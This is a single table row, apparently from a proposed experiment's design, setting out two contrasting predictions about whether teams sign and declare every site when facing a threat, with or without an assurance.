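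| The proposed experiment | More teams sign and declare every site when they face a threat, at least with an assurance | Fewer teams do so in both threat arms, even with an assurance |
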